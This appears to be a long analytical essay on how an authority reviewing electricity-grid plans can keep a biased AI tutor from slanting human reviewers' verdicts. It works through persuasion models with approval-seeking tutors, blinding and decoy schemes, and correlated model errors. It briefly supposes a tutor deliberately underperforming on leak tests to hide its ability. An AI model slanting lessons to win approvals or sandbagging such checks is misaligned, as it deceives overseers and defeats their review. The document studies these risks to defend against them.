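Both beliefs can't be 45% or more if their average is 30%. The tutor can therefore make only one report look favourable, and it chooses the bad one because bad reports are more common. It teaches that all 300 sound plans and 300 of the unsound ones produce bad reports, while the other 400 unsound plans produce good reports. Reviewers then approve the 600 plans with bad reports, of which 75 are sound, and reject the 400 with good reports, of which 175 are unsound. They are right about 250 plans, or 25%.

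If the tutor may put two incompatible lessons into the curriculum, it again wins every approval. In the first lesson, which comes from the late case, all sound plans and half of the unsound ones get bad reports. In the second, all sound plans and half of the unsound ones get good reports. After a bad report, the fits of the two lessons are 65% and 35%; after a good report, they are 35% and 65%. The reviewers therefore adopt the lesson that the tutor made for the report they receive, and either way their belief that the plan is sound is 46%. Adding the honest lesson to the curriculum doesn't help, because its fit is 60% for a bad report and 40% for a good one, so one of the tutor's lessons always fits better.

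| What the tutor does | Plans approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches honestly | 40% | 75% |
| Wants approval, teaches after seeing the report | 100% | 30% |
| Wants approval, gives one early lesson | 60% | 25% |
| Wants approval, gives two incompatible early lessons | 100% | 30% |

Reviewers who rejected every plan without looking at it would be right 70% of the time, far more often than reviewers taught by a tutor that gains from approvals. Limiting the tutor to one lesson reduces approvals by 40%, but this doesn't help the reviewers, because the plans they now reject are the ones most likely to be sound. Fixing the lesson before plans are proposed is therefore no substitute for removing the tutor's stake in approvals. A tutor without that stake has no reason to teach reviewers to read the report backwards, whenever it teaches.

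Ispano also concludes from the same theory that people may do better if the persuader knows the truth in advance. Suppose the tutor knows whether the plan is sound but hasn't seen the report. If the plan is sound, a good report is likely, so the tutor keeps the honest reading. If the plan is unsound, the tutor teaches the reversed reading. Correct verdicts rise from 25% to 40%, which is still low, but it means that keeping a biased tutor ignorant doesn't always help the reviewers.

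The lock is still useful because it gives the authority time to check the lessons. Testing the reversed lesson on old grids would show that something was badly wrong, because people who learned it would sort them with 25% accuracy. Comparing the two incompatible lessons would reveal the contradiction, since sound plans can't all get bad reports and all get good ones. If a lesson arrives with the report, the authority has little time for either check.

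### How much depends on naive reviewers

These calculations assume reviewers who are easy to fool. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't form their own interpretations, don't discount a lesson because its author is biased, and don't consider that the author could choose the lesson after seeing the facts. Aina likewise assumes that learners have no prior view about which lessons are likely to be true.

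The grid reviewers would be completely protected if they knew just one more thing, that a good report is better news than a bad one. Ispano notes that people who can tell which of two pieces of evidence is more favourable may refuse any lesson that reverses their order. No lesson the reviewers accept could then raise their belief after a bad report above the 30% they started with. All three of the tutor's strategies would fail, and the best it could do is let them approve the good reports. The most valuable thing to put in a curriculum is therefore probably the direction of each kind of evidence, checked against measurements of real grids. In the original grid case, however, the reviewers had pages of readings and did not know which patterns were reassuring.

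It also helps if reviewers weigh the lessons together instead of adopting the one that fits better. Suppose they start by giving the two incompatible lessons equal credit. Under one lesson, 300 of 650 bad reports are about sound plans, and under the other, none of 350 are. Together that is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, the same as the reviewers' initial estimate, so they reject the plan. They would reject every plan this way and be right 70% of the time. Aina proves more generally that averaging produces less biased beliefs than adopting the best fit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, whose setting has late lessons, report that their main results stayed qualitatively the same with sceptical and averaging learners.

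A higher bar for approval also protects reviewers, but not against every combination of lessons. Under Ispano's rule, no lesson can raise the belief that a plan is sound after a report above the share of sound plans divided by how common the report is. For a bad report, that limit is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If reviewers required a 55% chance that a plan is sound, neither a late lesson nor a single early one could get a plan with a bad report approved. Two early lessons still could, unless the reviewers also had the honest lesson, because it would fit a bad report better than a lesson that raised the belief to 55%.

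Real inspections give a biased tutor more room than this because they have many possible outcomes, most of them rare. A pattern that turns up in a fifth of inspections has no ceiling, because 0.3/0.2 is more than 100%. Aina proves that a persuader who can offer several lessons can produce any beliefs if the starting probability of the least likely state is at least one divided by the number of possible observations. With 30% of plans sound, four kinds of report are enough. Aina also shows that a lesson people already hold limits what the persuader can do, which is a reason to teach reviewers something well tested before they meet the tutor.

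None of this settles how real people behave. Writing down their own interpretation first did not measurably protect the investors in Barron and Fries's short online experiment. But reviewers of a grid plan would be professionals with time to think and a reputation to lose, so a better comparison is the judges who were taught economics by an organisation with wealthy backers.

### Economics courses for federal judges

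From 1976 to 1998 the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week economics course once or twice a year. Its founder, Henry Manne, was a leading figure in law and economics, the movement to analyse legal rules by their costs and benefits. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. They accepted judges in the order they applied, and both Democratic and Republican appointees attended. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who took the course, wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun". By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had taken it.

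The judges' training resembles a fixed curriculum in that the lecturers taught supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics without any particular case in mind. They couldn't know which cases a judge would later hear.

The money came largely from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled that he asked eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, with an appeal that focused on antitrust law, and that all eleven paid. The lecturers included both Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, said that the liberal economists got topics far from their own concerns, and that a liberal teaching supply and demand was "hardly dangerous". Whoever chose the topics had more influence than the seemingly balanced list of lecturers would suggest.

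Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how the course affected judges' decisions. They included only judges who attended at some point, and compared how each judge changed after attending with how colleagues on the same court changed over the same period. The course was oversubscribed for most of its first decade, so when a judge got a place was partly a matter of luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had attended heard cases similar to their colleagues'.

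The judges' language changed first. Ash and colleagues scored appeal court opinions by how close their wording was to a list of economic terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". In the early years the course raised this score by about half a standard deviation, though the effect faded in the long run. The judges did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have taken up the concepts but not the numerical methods.

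After the course, appeal judges also became about 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences grew about 19.6% longer. The course didn't emphasise criminal law, so judges apparently carried a general way of thinking over into criminal cases. The likelihood of prison rose by 8 points for non-drug crimes, while the rise for drug offences was smaller and not statistically significant. Ash and colleagues connect that difference with lecturers such as Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs. On antitrust, the subject Manne had raised with the corporations, they had only about 100 cases for their main comparison and couldn't establish a clear effect.

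The result on agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In the main analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because their views were changing anyway. This earlier trend disappears, and the jump after the course remains, when the analysis accounts for how many colleagues had attended or allows each judge a separate trend over time. Even so, Ash and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that judges who were already becoming more conservative chose when to attend. For sentencing, they found no effect before the course, but a further test couldn't exclude a more complicated earlier trend. The language result shows the least sign of a trend before attendance.

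The lectures may not account for the whole effect. The organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. An authority that taught reviewers for two weeks and then had no further contact with them might see a smaller effect.

The study measured whether the judges' decisions changed but had no way to determine which decisions were correct, so it doesn't show that the judges were fooled either. Earlier work that Ash and colleagues cite found that judges with economics training had fewer of their antitrust decisions appealed, so some of what they learned may have made them better judges.

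The course casts doubt on the idea that experienced professionals will resist a slanted curriculum. Ash and colleagues suggest that the judges would have seen through crude propaganda, and that economics persuaded them because academic standards limited what the lecturers could claim. People can reasonably learn from a biased teacher whose methods limit the answers they can give. But this means an AI tutor's curriculum can be rigorous and name no plan, yet still move every later verdict in one direction, and the more rigorous it is, the more willingly good reviewers will follow it. Checking the lessons for errors wouldn't reveal this slant, since Ash and colleagues say that nothing in the course lay outside mainstream economics. The authority would also have to ask who chose the subjects, and what a different set of equally sound lessons would have led reviewers to do.

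### Who may write the curriculum

A dispute over the judges' handbook that took 14 years to update shows how hard it can be to agree on an author. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* is a joint product of the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies' project page, *Science for Judges*, describes it as a primary reference for federal judges on science, technology and medicine. The fourth edition was the first to include a chapter on climate science, written by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University.

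At the time, plaintiffs in nearly two dozen lawsuits were trying to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage. Twenty-seven state attorneys general demanded on 29 January 2026 that the Federal Judicial Center withdraw the chapter (Wentz and Horton, 2026, *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*). The Center removed it in early February, and the National Academies took it down from their own website in August.

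The critics object both to what the chapter taught and to who taught it. In an April 2026 letter, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) repeated the attorneys general's charge that the chapter would predispose judges in favour of the people suing. One critic quoted by ProPublica said the chapter assumed "certain bodies of evidence are automatically more credible than others". House Republicans complained that no scientists with differing views had independently reviewed it. The National Law Review (2026) covered a report by a group called the Oversight Project alleging that the chapter's writers had copied passages from an earlier academic paper.

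In a statement quoted by Mogensen in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*, the chapter's authors defended their work, saying that scientists, judges and staff of both institutions had reviewed it and that it had met the same standards as every other chapter. Twenty-eight of the manual's co-authors called the removal a political attack. Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress asked the Center to restore the chapter, saying that "partisan actors should have no input" into what counts as reliable information. Clark reports that they also argued the chapter helped courts assess the credibility and weight of different sources.

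In March, Republican attorneys general asked the administration to revoke federal grants to both institutions. In July, President Trump, who called the climate guidance "biased" and "fraudulent", ordered officials to look at the National Academies' funding. On 7 August, the National Academy of Sciences announced an independent review of how the chapter came about and said it would keep the chapter off its website in the meantime. Its statement, *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), cites a duty to examine such questions honestly. The review covers the procedures, not the validity of climate science.

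The most damaging evidence about the procedures came out on 30 September, in a report by the House Judiciary Committee's staff. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, describes the emails it contains. Pielke is a critic of the chapter, and the committee had been campaigning against it, so both had reasons to choose the most embarrassing messages. According to this account, the National Academies first invited Michael Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on an article by Burger, Wentz and Horton. Burger runs the Columbia centre that Wentz and Horton are affiliated with, and also works with a law firm that represents many of the governments suing the oil companies. In March 2023 the Federal Judicial Center advised Burger not to be an author because of the litigation work. Burger agreed, but went on helping with the drafting and editing "behind the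 scenes", as Burger put it. Pielke calculates that more than 40% of the text in the sections on linking extreme weather to climate change came from the earlier article. The chapter acknowledges in a footnote that it drew on that article.

These emails bear on Burger's stake but don't show that anything in the chapter is false, since a person with a stake can write an accurate lesson. The Center had decided the stake was serious enough to keep Burger's name off the chapter, but much of the substance still came from Burger's article. An authority would make the same mistake if it barred the proposer's developer from writing the lessons but let the tutor copy them from the developer's teaching material. A rule on conflicts of interest has to cover everyone who drafts or edits a lesson and every text the lesson draws on heavily.

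The dispute was still open in early December 2026. The National Academy of Sciences had announced the start of its review, and a spokesperson had expected it to finish by the fall, but no result appears to have come out. Some critics want more of the manual removed. Watts Up With That's *Manual for judges saying "How Science Works" is very wrong on climate science* (2026), a post on a website that campaigns against mainstream climate science, demands the removal of the general chapter on how science works as well.

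Each side is in effect accusing the other of deciding what to teach based on whom it would help. The critics believe that people with an interest in pending lawsuits shaped the lesson to win them. The defenders believe that politicians removed the lesson because of whom it would help in those lawsuits. Both complaints are plausible because the lawsuits existed before the chapter did. Once people know which side a lesson favours, neither adding it nor deleting it looks neutral, and it might be hard to find an expert with no opinion on the outcome.

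An authority reviewing grid plans can settle the rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. Before it invites plans, it can choose who will write and critique the lessons, including experts who disagree with one another. Its rule for removing a lesson should be as strict as its rule for adding one. If someone finds a factual error, the authority should correct it openly and have reviewers vote again on every plan the error could have affected. A lesson should stay until the round is over if the only complaint is that it makes one plan look bad.

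## Blinding the tutor to the plan under review

The tutor can prepare locked lessons for many possible findings in advance, but reviewers who have read a plan will eventually ask about something nobody foresaw, and the tutor will have to teach live. A tutor that knows what is in the plan can then choose its answer to help or undermine the plan, which blinding is meant to prevent.

### Experts who knew which side had hired them

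The best evidence that this knowledge matters comes from expert witnesses, most of whom are trying to be fair. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same real case files of sex offenders on two standard tests of risk. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who claimed to be working for the prosecution in half the meetings and for the defence in the rest. Only four experts guessed that the job was an experiment.

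On one of the tests, a checklist of psychopathic traits, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person land within two points of each other 92% of the time. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The difference was smaller on the second test, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement, but a lesson leaves more to judgement than either test.

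Who hired an expert has no bearing on how dangerous an offender is, so the experiment shows that at least one group's scores were inaccurate. It can't show which group, because nobody knew the correct scores. It also didn't include experts who were unaware of which side had hired them, so it doesn't measure how much blinding would have helped. Besides learning the client's name, the experts heard a pep talk from the lawyer, whose arguments may explain some of the effect.

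A tutor is more likely to slant its emphasis than to give a wrong number. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, looked for both kinds of bias in 159 people who knew how to assess witnesses. Participants read about an ambiguous abuse case after reading a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the witness's credibility didn't differ significantly by client, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and earlier attempts to produce the bias with such letters had mixed results. Half of the participants also used a structured method for comparing explanations, which made no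 significant difference to either measure. So it is probably safer to keep the client's identity from an expert than to rely on the expert to correct for it.

### What to withhold and what to tell

The authority should keep the plan from the tutor, along with its author, its date and the names of those who would gain from it. Even the date could help the tutor identify the plan. If a company announces a scheme for three large power stations and a request for lessons arrives a week later, the tutor could guess that the scheme is the plan under review. For the same reason, the tutor shouldn't be able to search the web while it teaches, except perhaps in an archive that ends before the authority invited plans.

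The tutor still has to know who it is teaching and why. In the grid case, the authority can explain that the reviewers understand basic electricity, will read results from simulated faults, and must judge whether a network would keep working through a storm. It can also share facts that apply to every plan, such as the region's weather. That is enough for the tutor to teach both settling speed and spread, and how to weigh one against the other. The authority doesn't tell the tutor that the plan under review does well on speed and badly on spread. Before sharing any detail, the authority should ask whether it would help the tutor work out which lesson favours the plan.

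Hiding the plan's author may take more than deleting a name, especially if the tutor and the proposer are related models. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. But *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that each of five models was less uncertain about the next word when processing its own text than when processing any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in the smallest models tested and grew with size. Lower uncertainty doesn't mean that a model can identify who wrote a text or that its behavior changes as a result. Still, the authority can easily reduce the risk by paraphrasing anything it takes from the plan. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an AI agent that identified who wrote news articles, partly from their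 style. They found that guided rewriting made the writers harder to identify while preserving the articles' meaning.

### How the plan leaks anyway

A request for a lesson hints at the reviewers' concerns even before they ask a question. If they want to learn how disturbances spread, something in the readings probably worried them. A tutor that wanted the plan approved could infer this and teach them that spread seldom matters.

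A reviewer's questions reveal more about the plan. If the reviewer asks whether it is a problem that a fault reaches eleven substations but dies out in two seconds, the tutor learns both the plan's main weakness and its main strength. Even the timing of questions can reveal something, since a burst of them the day after the inspector files a report suggests that the report contained a surprise.

The tutor may also infer the purpose of a request from context. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version dated September 2026, measures how well current models do this. Its researchers audited 576 studies in which AI agents simulate human groups, then gave six frontier models the agents' instructions and asked what the experiment was and what result its designers expected. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models. The researchers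 attribute the increase to more capable models, though the two sets of papers also differed.

Recognition depended heavily on how familiar the set-up was. The models identified about 84% of the studies built on strategic games and dilemmas, many of them textbook classics, but only about 48% of those on social cognition. A new grid plan isn't in any textbook, so a tutor would probably find it harder to identify. But the tutor could slant its teaching without identifying the plan, as long as it could tell which conclusion to favor.

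Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a simulation's purpose. In one simulation, three agents decided whether to be friends or enemies. A well-known theory predicts that they will settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the instructions spelled out the relationships, 60.7% of the outcomes fitted the theory, and agents often cited it in their reasoning. When the simulation was redesigned so that agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% fitted. The redesign also changed other things, including the agents' personalities, so recognition probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

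Models do worse at reconstructing a complete set of aims. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave mid-sized open models the steps that a simulated user expected a robot to take, plus some of the user's goals, and asked them to name all of the goals. The best result was on problems about planetary rovers, where one model found 75% of the hidden goals and named the full set, with no false additions, in 56% of the problems. On problems about satellites, the same model found 55% of the hidden goals but got the full set only 15% of the time. A blinded tutor wouldn't see a whole plan, as these models did, but larger models would probably do better. The models also did much better on some kinds of problem after asking the user questions. An authority should therefore be as careful about the questions a tutor asks as about the ones it receives.

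### Filtering, batching and staging

The simplest remedy is a go-between, a person or separate program that passes messages between the reviewers and the tutor and removes identifying details. The go-between might turn the question about eleven substations into "How should one weigh how far a disturbance spreads against how quickly it settles?" This hides the plan, but it also removes the numbers that the reviewer needed help with. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on protecting private details in requests to AI systems, describes the same trade-off, in which the details that matter most to the answer are the riskiest to change or remove. Removing explicit details also leaves implicit signals in place.

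One solution in *PromptPET* is to keep an important detail and surround it with other information. For the grid, the go-between could send the tutor a table of twenty combinations of spread and settling time, only one of them real, and ask it to explain how to judge each. The reviewers would then read the row that applies to them. The answer is longer and less personal, and someone has to invent nineteen plausible rows.

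Batching hides the timing of questions. The go-between collects questions from the reviewers of every plan and sends them to the tutor once a week in random order. The tutor can't tell which questions belong together or which followed the inspector's report. But a reviewer who is confused on Monday has to wait until Friday, and weekly exchanges teach less well than conversation. If there is only one plan, batching still hides when reviewers asked each question, but there are no questions about other plans to mix in.

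*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgements after being told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some forensic laboratories now withhold that kind of information. But examiners often need information that could bias them, such as the suspect's print, which they must eventually see to make a comparison.

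The solution is to control the order in which examiners see the evidence. Under linear sequential unmasking, they study the evidence from the scene before they see anything from the suspect. Examiners who have already seen a suspect's print can start to find its features in the print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing* notes that such circular reasoning played a role in the FBI laboratory's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield, and that the laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of that mistake. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the procedure, which starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. For instance, a handwriting expert studies the disputed letter before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

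An authority can unmask a plan to its tutor in the same way. First the tutor learns only the subject and writes a general lesson. Then the tutor learns what kinds of readings the reviewers have and adds to the lesson. It sees the reviewers' question, without names or places, only if they are still stuck. The authority locks each lesson, so the tutor may add to it but not rewrite it. If the tutor first taught that spread matters as much as speed, and decides after seeing the readings that spread hardly matters, the reviewers can see the change and ask for a reason. The authority can't take back what the tutor has learned, so it should use a copy of the tutor with no memory of this plan for the next one.

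### One real topic among nine decoys

The go-between can also hide the real request among false ones. Suppose the reviewers need a lesson on how far disturbances spread. The go-between sends the tutor that request mixed in random order with nine decoys, on subjects like ageing transformers, battery storage and restarting a grid after a blackout. The tutor writes all ten lessons, and the reviewers read the one they need.

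To find out whether the real topic stands out, the authority can take requests from past reviews, mix each with nine decoys and ask the tutor to pick the real one. A tutor that can't tell will be right 10% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time, something is leaking. Suppose the tutor recognises the real topic in a share *r* of rounds and guesses at random in the rest. Then

*r* + (1 − *r*)/10 = 0.30,

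which makes *r* about 0.22. The decoys would be failing completely in two rounds out of nine.

A handful of rounds is too few to show whether the tutor is doing better than chance. A tutor that guesses at random will get three or more right out of ten about 7% of the time, but 15 or more right out of 50 less than once in 10,000 tries. The rounds take little work, since the tutor only has to read the requests. A tutor could hide its advantage by guessing wrong on purpose, so the authority should have other models guess as well.

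Using decoys requires ten lessons for every one the reviewers need. An AI tutor may write them with little effort, and the authority can keep the spare lessons for later reviews. The follow-up questions take more work. If reviewers ask about the lesson they are using and nobody asks about the other nine, the tutor will soon be able to identify the real one, so someone has to pose as a confused student and ask about every decoy. The go-between must also reuse the same decoys when reviewers come back to a topic. If the real topic, spread, appears in two weekly batches and the nine other subjects are new each time, a tutor that has a record of the first batch can immediately identify the real topic.

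The decoys have to be believable too. The authority could take them from reviewers' questions about earlier plans, since one oddly specific request would stand out among nine textbook headings. People have long used decoys to disguise web searches. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) cites earlier work which concluded that keywords can't disguise a search perfectly, because the real and dummy searches would have to be indistinguishable. Imperfect decoys can still help. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), an observer tried to reconstruct what someone had asked an AI research agent from the websites the agent visited. Adding a single decoy request on a similar topic lowered an AI judge's score for the reconstruction by 0.23. A tutor is harder to fool than someone watching web traffic, because it reads the requests themselves.

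### Blinded experts and the people who believe them

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed blinding for American courts, where each side chooses and pays its own experts, sometimes with absurd results. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, cite a comparison of radiologists in asbestos cases. Those working for plaintiffs found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while supposedly independent reviewers found them 4.5% of the time. The defendants' lawyers were behind the independent review, so neither figure deserves much trust.

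Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* proposes a protocol in which a go-between chooses an expert without bias, for example at random from a screened list, and the expert gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* explains that the expert learns who the client is only after putting the opinion in writing. A lawyer who dislikes the opinion can drop it and hire an ordinary expert. But a lawyer who uses a blinded opinion in court must disclose every other blinded opinion they bought on the same question, so they can't keep buying opinions until they get a favorable one and then present it as unbiased. An authority that asks several blinded tutors for the same lesson needs a similar rule, or whoever picks the lesson can reintroduce the bias that blinding removed.

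The lawyer also supplies the case file, so an expert who doesn't know the client can still absorb the client's view if the file is one-sided. The go-between who words the requests to a blinded tutor can bias it in the same way, so the authority should keep the original questions with the filtered ones and publish both after the verdict.

Robertson and Yokum tested how jurors respond to blinded experts by showing 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged malpractice trial in which two medical experts testified. They randomly varied whether one expert or neither was blinded. When neither was, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Blinding an expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. Starting from 46%, that means roughly 63% finding negligence if the patient's expert was blinded and 30% if the doctor's was. Blinding also changed damages by more than $100,000.

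The experiment measured whether blinding made experts more credible, not whether it made their opinions more accurate. The result is a little alarming because Robertson and Yokum had written the case so that the care really was negligent. When the doctor's expert was blinded, the jurors' greater trust led more of them to the wrong answer. In a real court, blinded experts might be right more often and so deserve the extra trust. Blinding also doesn't always increase trust. In the follow-up studies in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, it made experts more credible in civil deliberations, but in a criminal trial it helped the defence and not the prosecution.

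Reviewers will probably trust their tutor more if they are told it can't see the plan, much as people trusted financial advisers who said they earned a flat fee. This would be so even if the tutor guessed the plan from the first question. The authority should therefore measure how well the tutor can guess the plan before it advertises the blinding, and tell reviewers what it found.

### A tutor that wants every plan approved

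Blinding can stop a tutor from slanting its lessons for or against one plan, but if the tutor gains from approvals in general, it can still teach leniently. If the real plan is hidden among nine decoys, the tutor can set low standards in all ten lessons. The authority therefore has to remove the tutor's stake in approvals separately.

Blinding also does not change opinions the tutor already holds. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most would work for either side, but 9% would accept requests from the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those who refused only the prosecution tended to be the most opposed to the death penalty. Hiding the client's name would stop these experts from choosing sides, but they would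 still hold the same opinions when they read the file. Similarly, a tutor that prefers large power stations can praise them in every lesson without knowing whether the current plan includes any.

The authority has to weigh these limited benefits against lessons that are less relevant to the plan. Suppose the plan connects distant substations with new control equipment, so that disturbances jump between them. A blinded tutor might teach the ordinary case, in which disturbances fade with distance, and the reviewers would then look for trouble in the wrong places.

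Forensic scientists have a similar argument about whether background information makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the decision mathematically. Irrelevant details can lead examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match, and Thompson found that even a small shift in what they accept can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The reply is convincing for fingerprints, because an examiner can compare two prints without knowing anything else about the crime. It is less convincing for teaching, because much more of the plan is relevant to a tutor's job, and a tutor that knows nothing about what its students will face can only teach general textbook material.

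The authority should decide how much to reveal based on what it has found out about the tutor. If it has looked hard for a stake and found none, it can move quickly through the stages of disclosure. If it suspects that the tutor favours one kind of plan, it should accept duller and more general lessons. Reviewers will often notice when a lesson doesn't fit the readings in front of them and can ask for another, but a lesson slanted to suit those readings would seem to fit perfectly.

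## Choosing a tutor that does not share the proposer's errors

Hiding the plan from a tutor stops it from tailoring its lessons to that plan, but the tutor can still share the proposer's errors, such as assuming that it hardly matters how far disturbances spread. An authority can reduce this risk by choosing a tutor with a different origin, though this usually brings less independence than people expect and can make the tutor less accurate.

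### What different tutors still share with the proposer

A developer first trains a base model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a particular job or style of answering. The tutor's training can start to differ from the proposer's at any stage.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how alike such models are. They gave 32 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) 250 unfinished prompts about subjects such as geography, history and code. For each prompt, they compared the 20 next words each model ranked highest near the end of its processing. They scored the overlap so that 0 means two models overlap no more than they would on unrelated prompts.

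| Tutor | What it still shares with the proposer | Average similarity of such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the proposer | Weights, data, developer and past rewards | Identical |
| A different fine-tune of the same base model | Most of what the base model learned | 0.33 |
| A different base model from the same developer | Probably much of the data and many of the training methods | 0.25 to 0.28 |
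| A model from another developer | Much of the public internet, and similar designs and methods | 0.17 |
| A model from another developer, trained on different data | Widespread human beliefs, and the difficulty of the subject | Not measured |

The most similar group, at 0.35, doesn't quite fit this order. One developer had trained its models separately on identical data, so they shared no weights. The group had only three pairs, but models that another company had trained on the same data with a different method also scored 0.35 against these models, while pairs with no known connection scored 0.15 in that comparison. Shared data may therefore matter as much as shared weights. An authority should ask who made a tutor and what text it learned from, although developers often don't disclose the text. It should also ask whether the tutor learned from the proposer's own outputs, which can pass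 on preferences as well as facts.

Similarity between two models' next-word predictions is only a rough guide to whether they make similar mistakes. To choose a tutor, the authority needs to know how often the tutor will be wrong when the proposer is wrong.

### The formula for false agreement

False agreement happens when two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that its frequency depends on exactly three numbers. Two are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The third is the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together:

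false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from finding the same claims misleading.

Suppose the proposer and the tutor each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, they both accept 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family (a developer's series, such as Llama or Qwen). That would add 0.36 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 3.2 percentage points, for a total of 4.2%. For models from different families, the average correlation was 0.26, which would give a total of 3.3%.

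So out of every 100 false claims, the proposer accepts ten. A tutor from the same family also accepts about four of those ten, and an equally accurate tutor from another family accepts about three. Now suppose the only outsider available is weaker and accepts 20% of false claims. At the lower correlation, it shares

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.26 × √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.051,

or about five of the proposer's ten errors. The authority would have done better with the proposer's relative.

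By the same formula, an outsider loses its advantage once it accepts about 15% of false claims. If its errors were completely unrelated to the proposer's, it could accept 42% before it did worse than the relative. Real independence would therefore make up for a large loss of accuracy, but a change of family makes up for only about five percentage points.

### What a different family is worth

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and the sentiment of film reviews. To compare families, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Across the datasets, the pairs of models gave 498 comparisons.

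With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another, it was 0.42 within and 0.35 across. The effect on false agreement was very small. With the first probe, the rate of false agreement was 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With the second, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across, so models from other families did slightly worse.

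Part of the reason is that two of the five families contained a single model, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could be paired only with models from other families, which made cross-family pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the error rates became similar, but changing families still reduced false agreement by only about one point with the first probe and not at all with the second. Individual comparisons ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An authority would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking whether the two models come from the same family.

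Two other studies also found a small gap between families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixed set of questions and on a harder set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations below come from different tasks, so they should only be compared within a row.

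| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Replacing a second copy with any other model makes a much bigger difference. In another of Chen's tests, errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar drop when 15 open-weight models estimated quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Whether the different models belonged to the same family made no clear difference.

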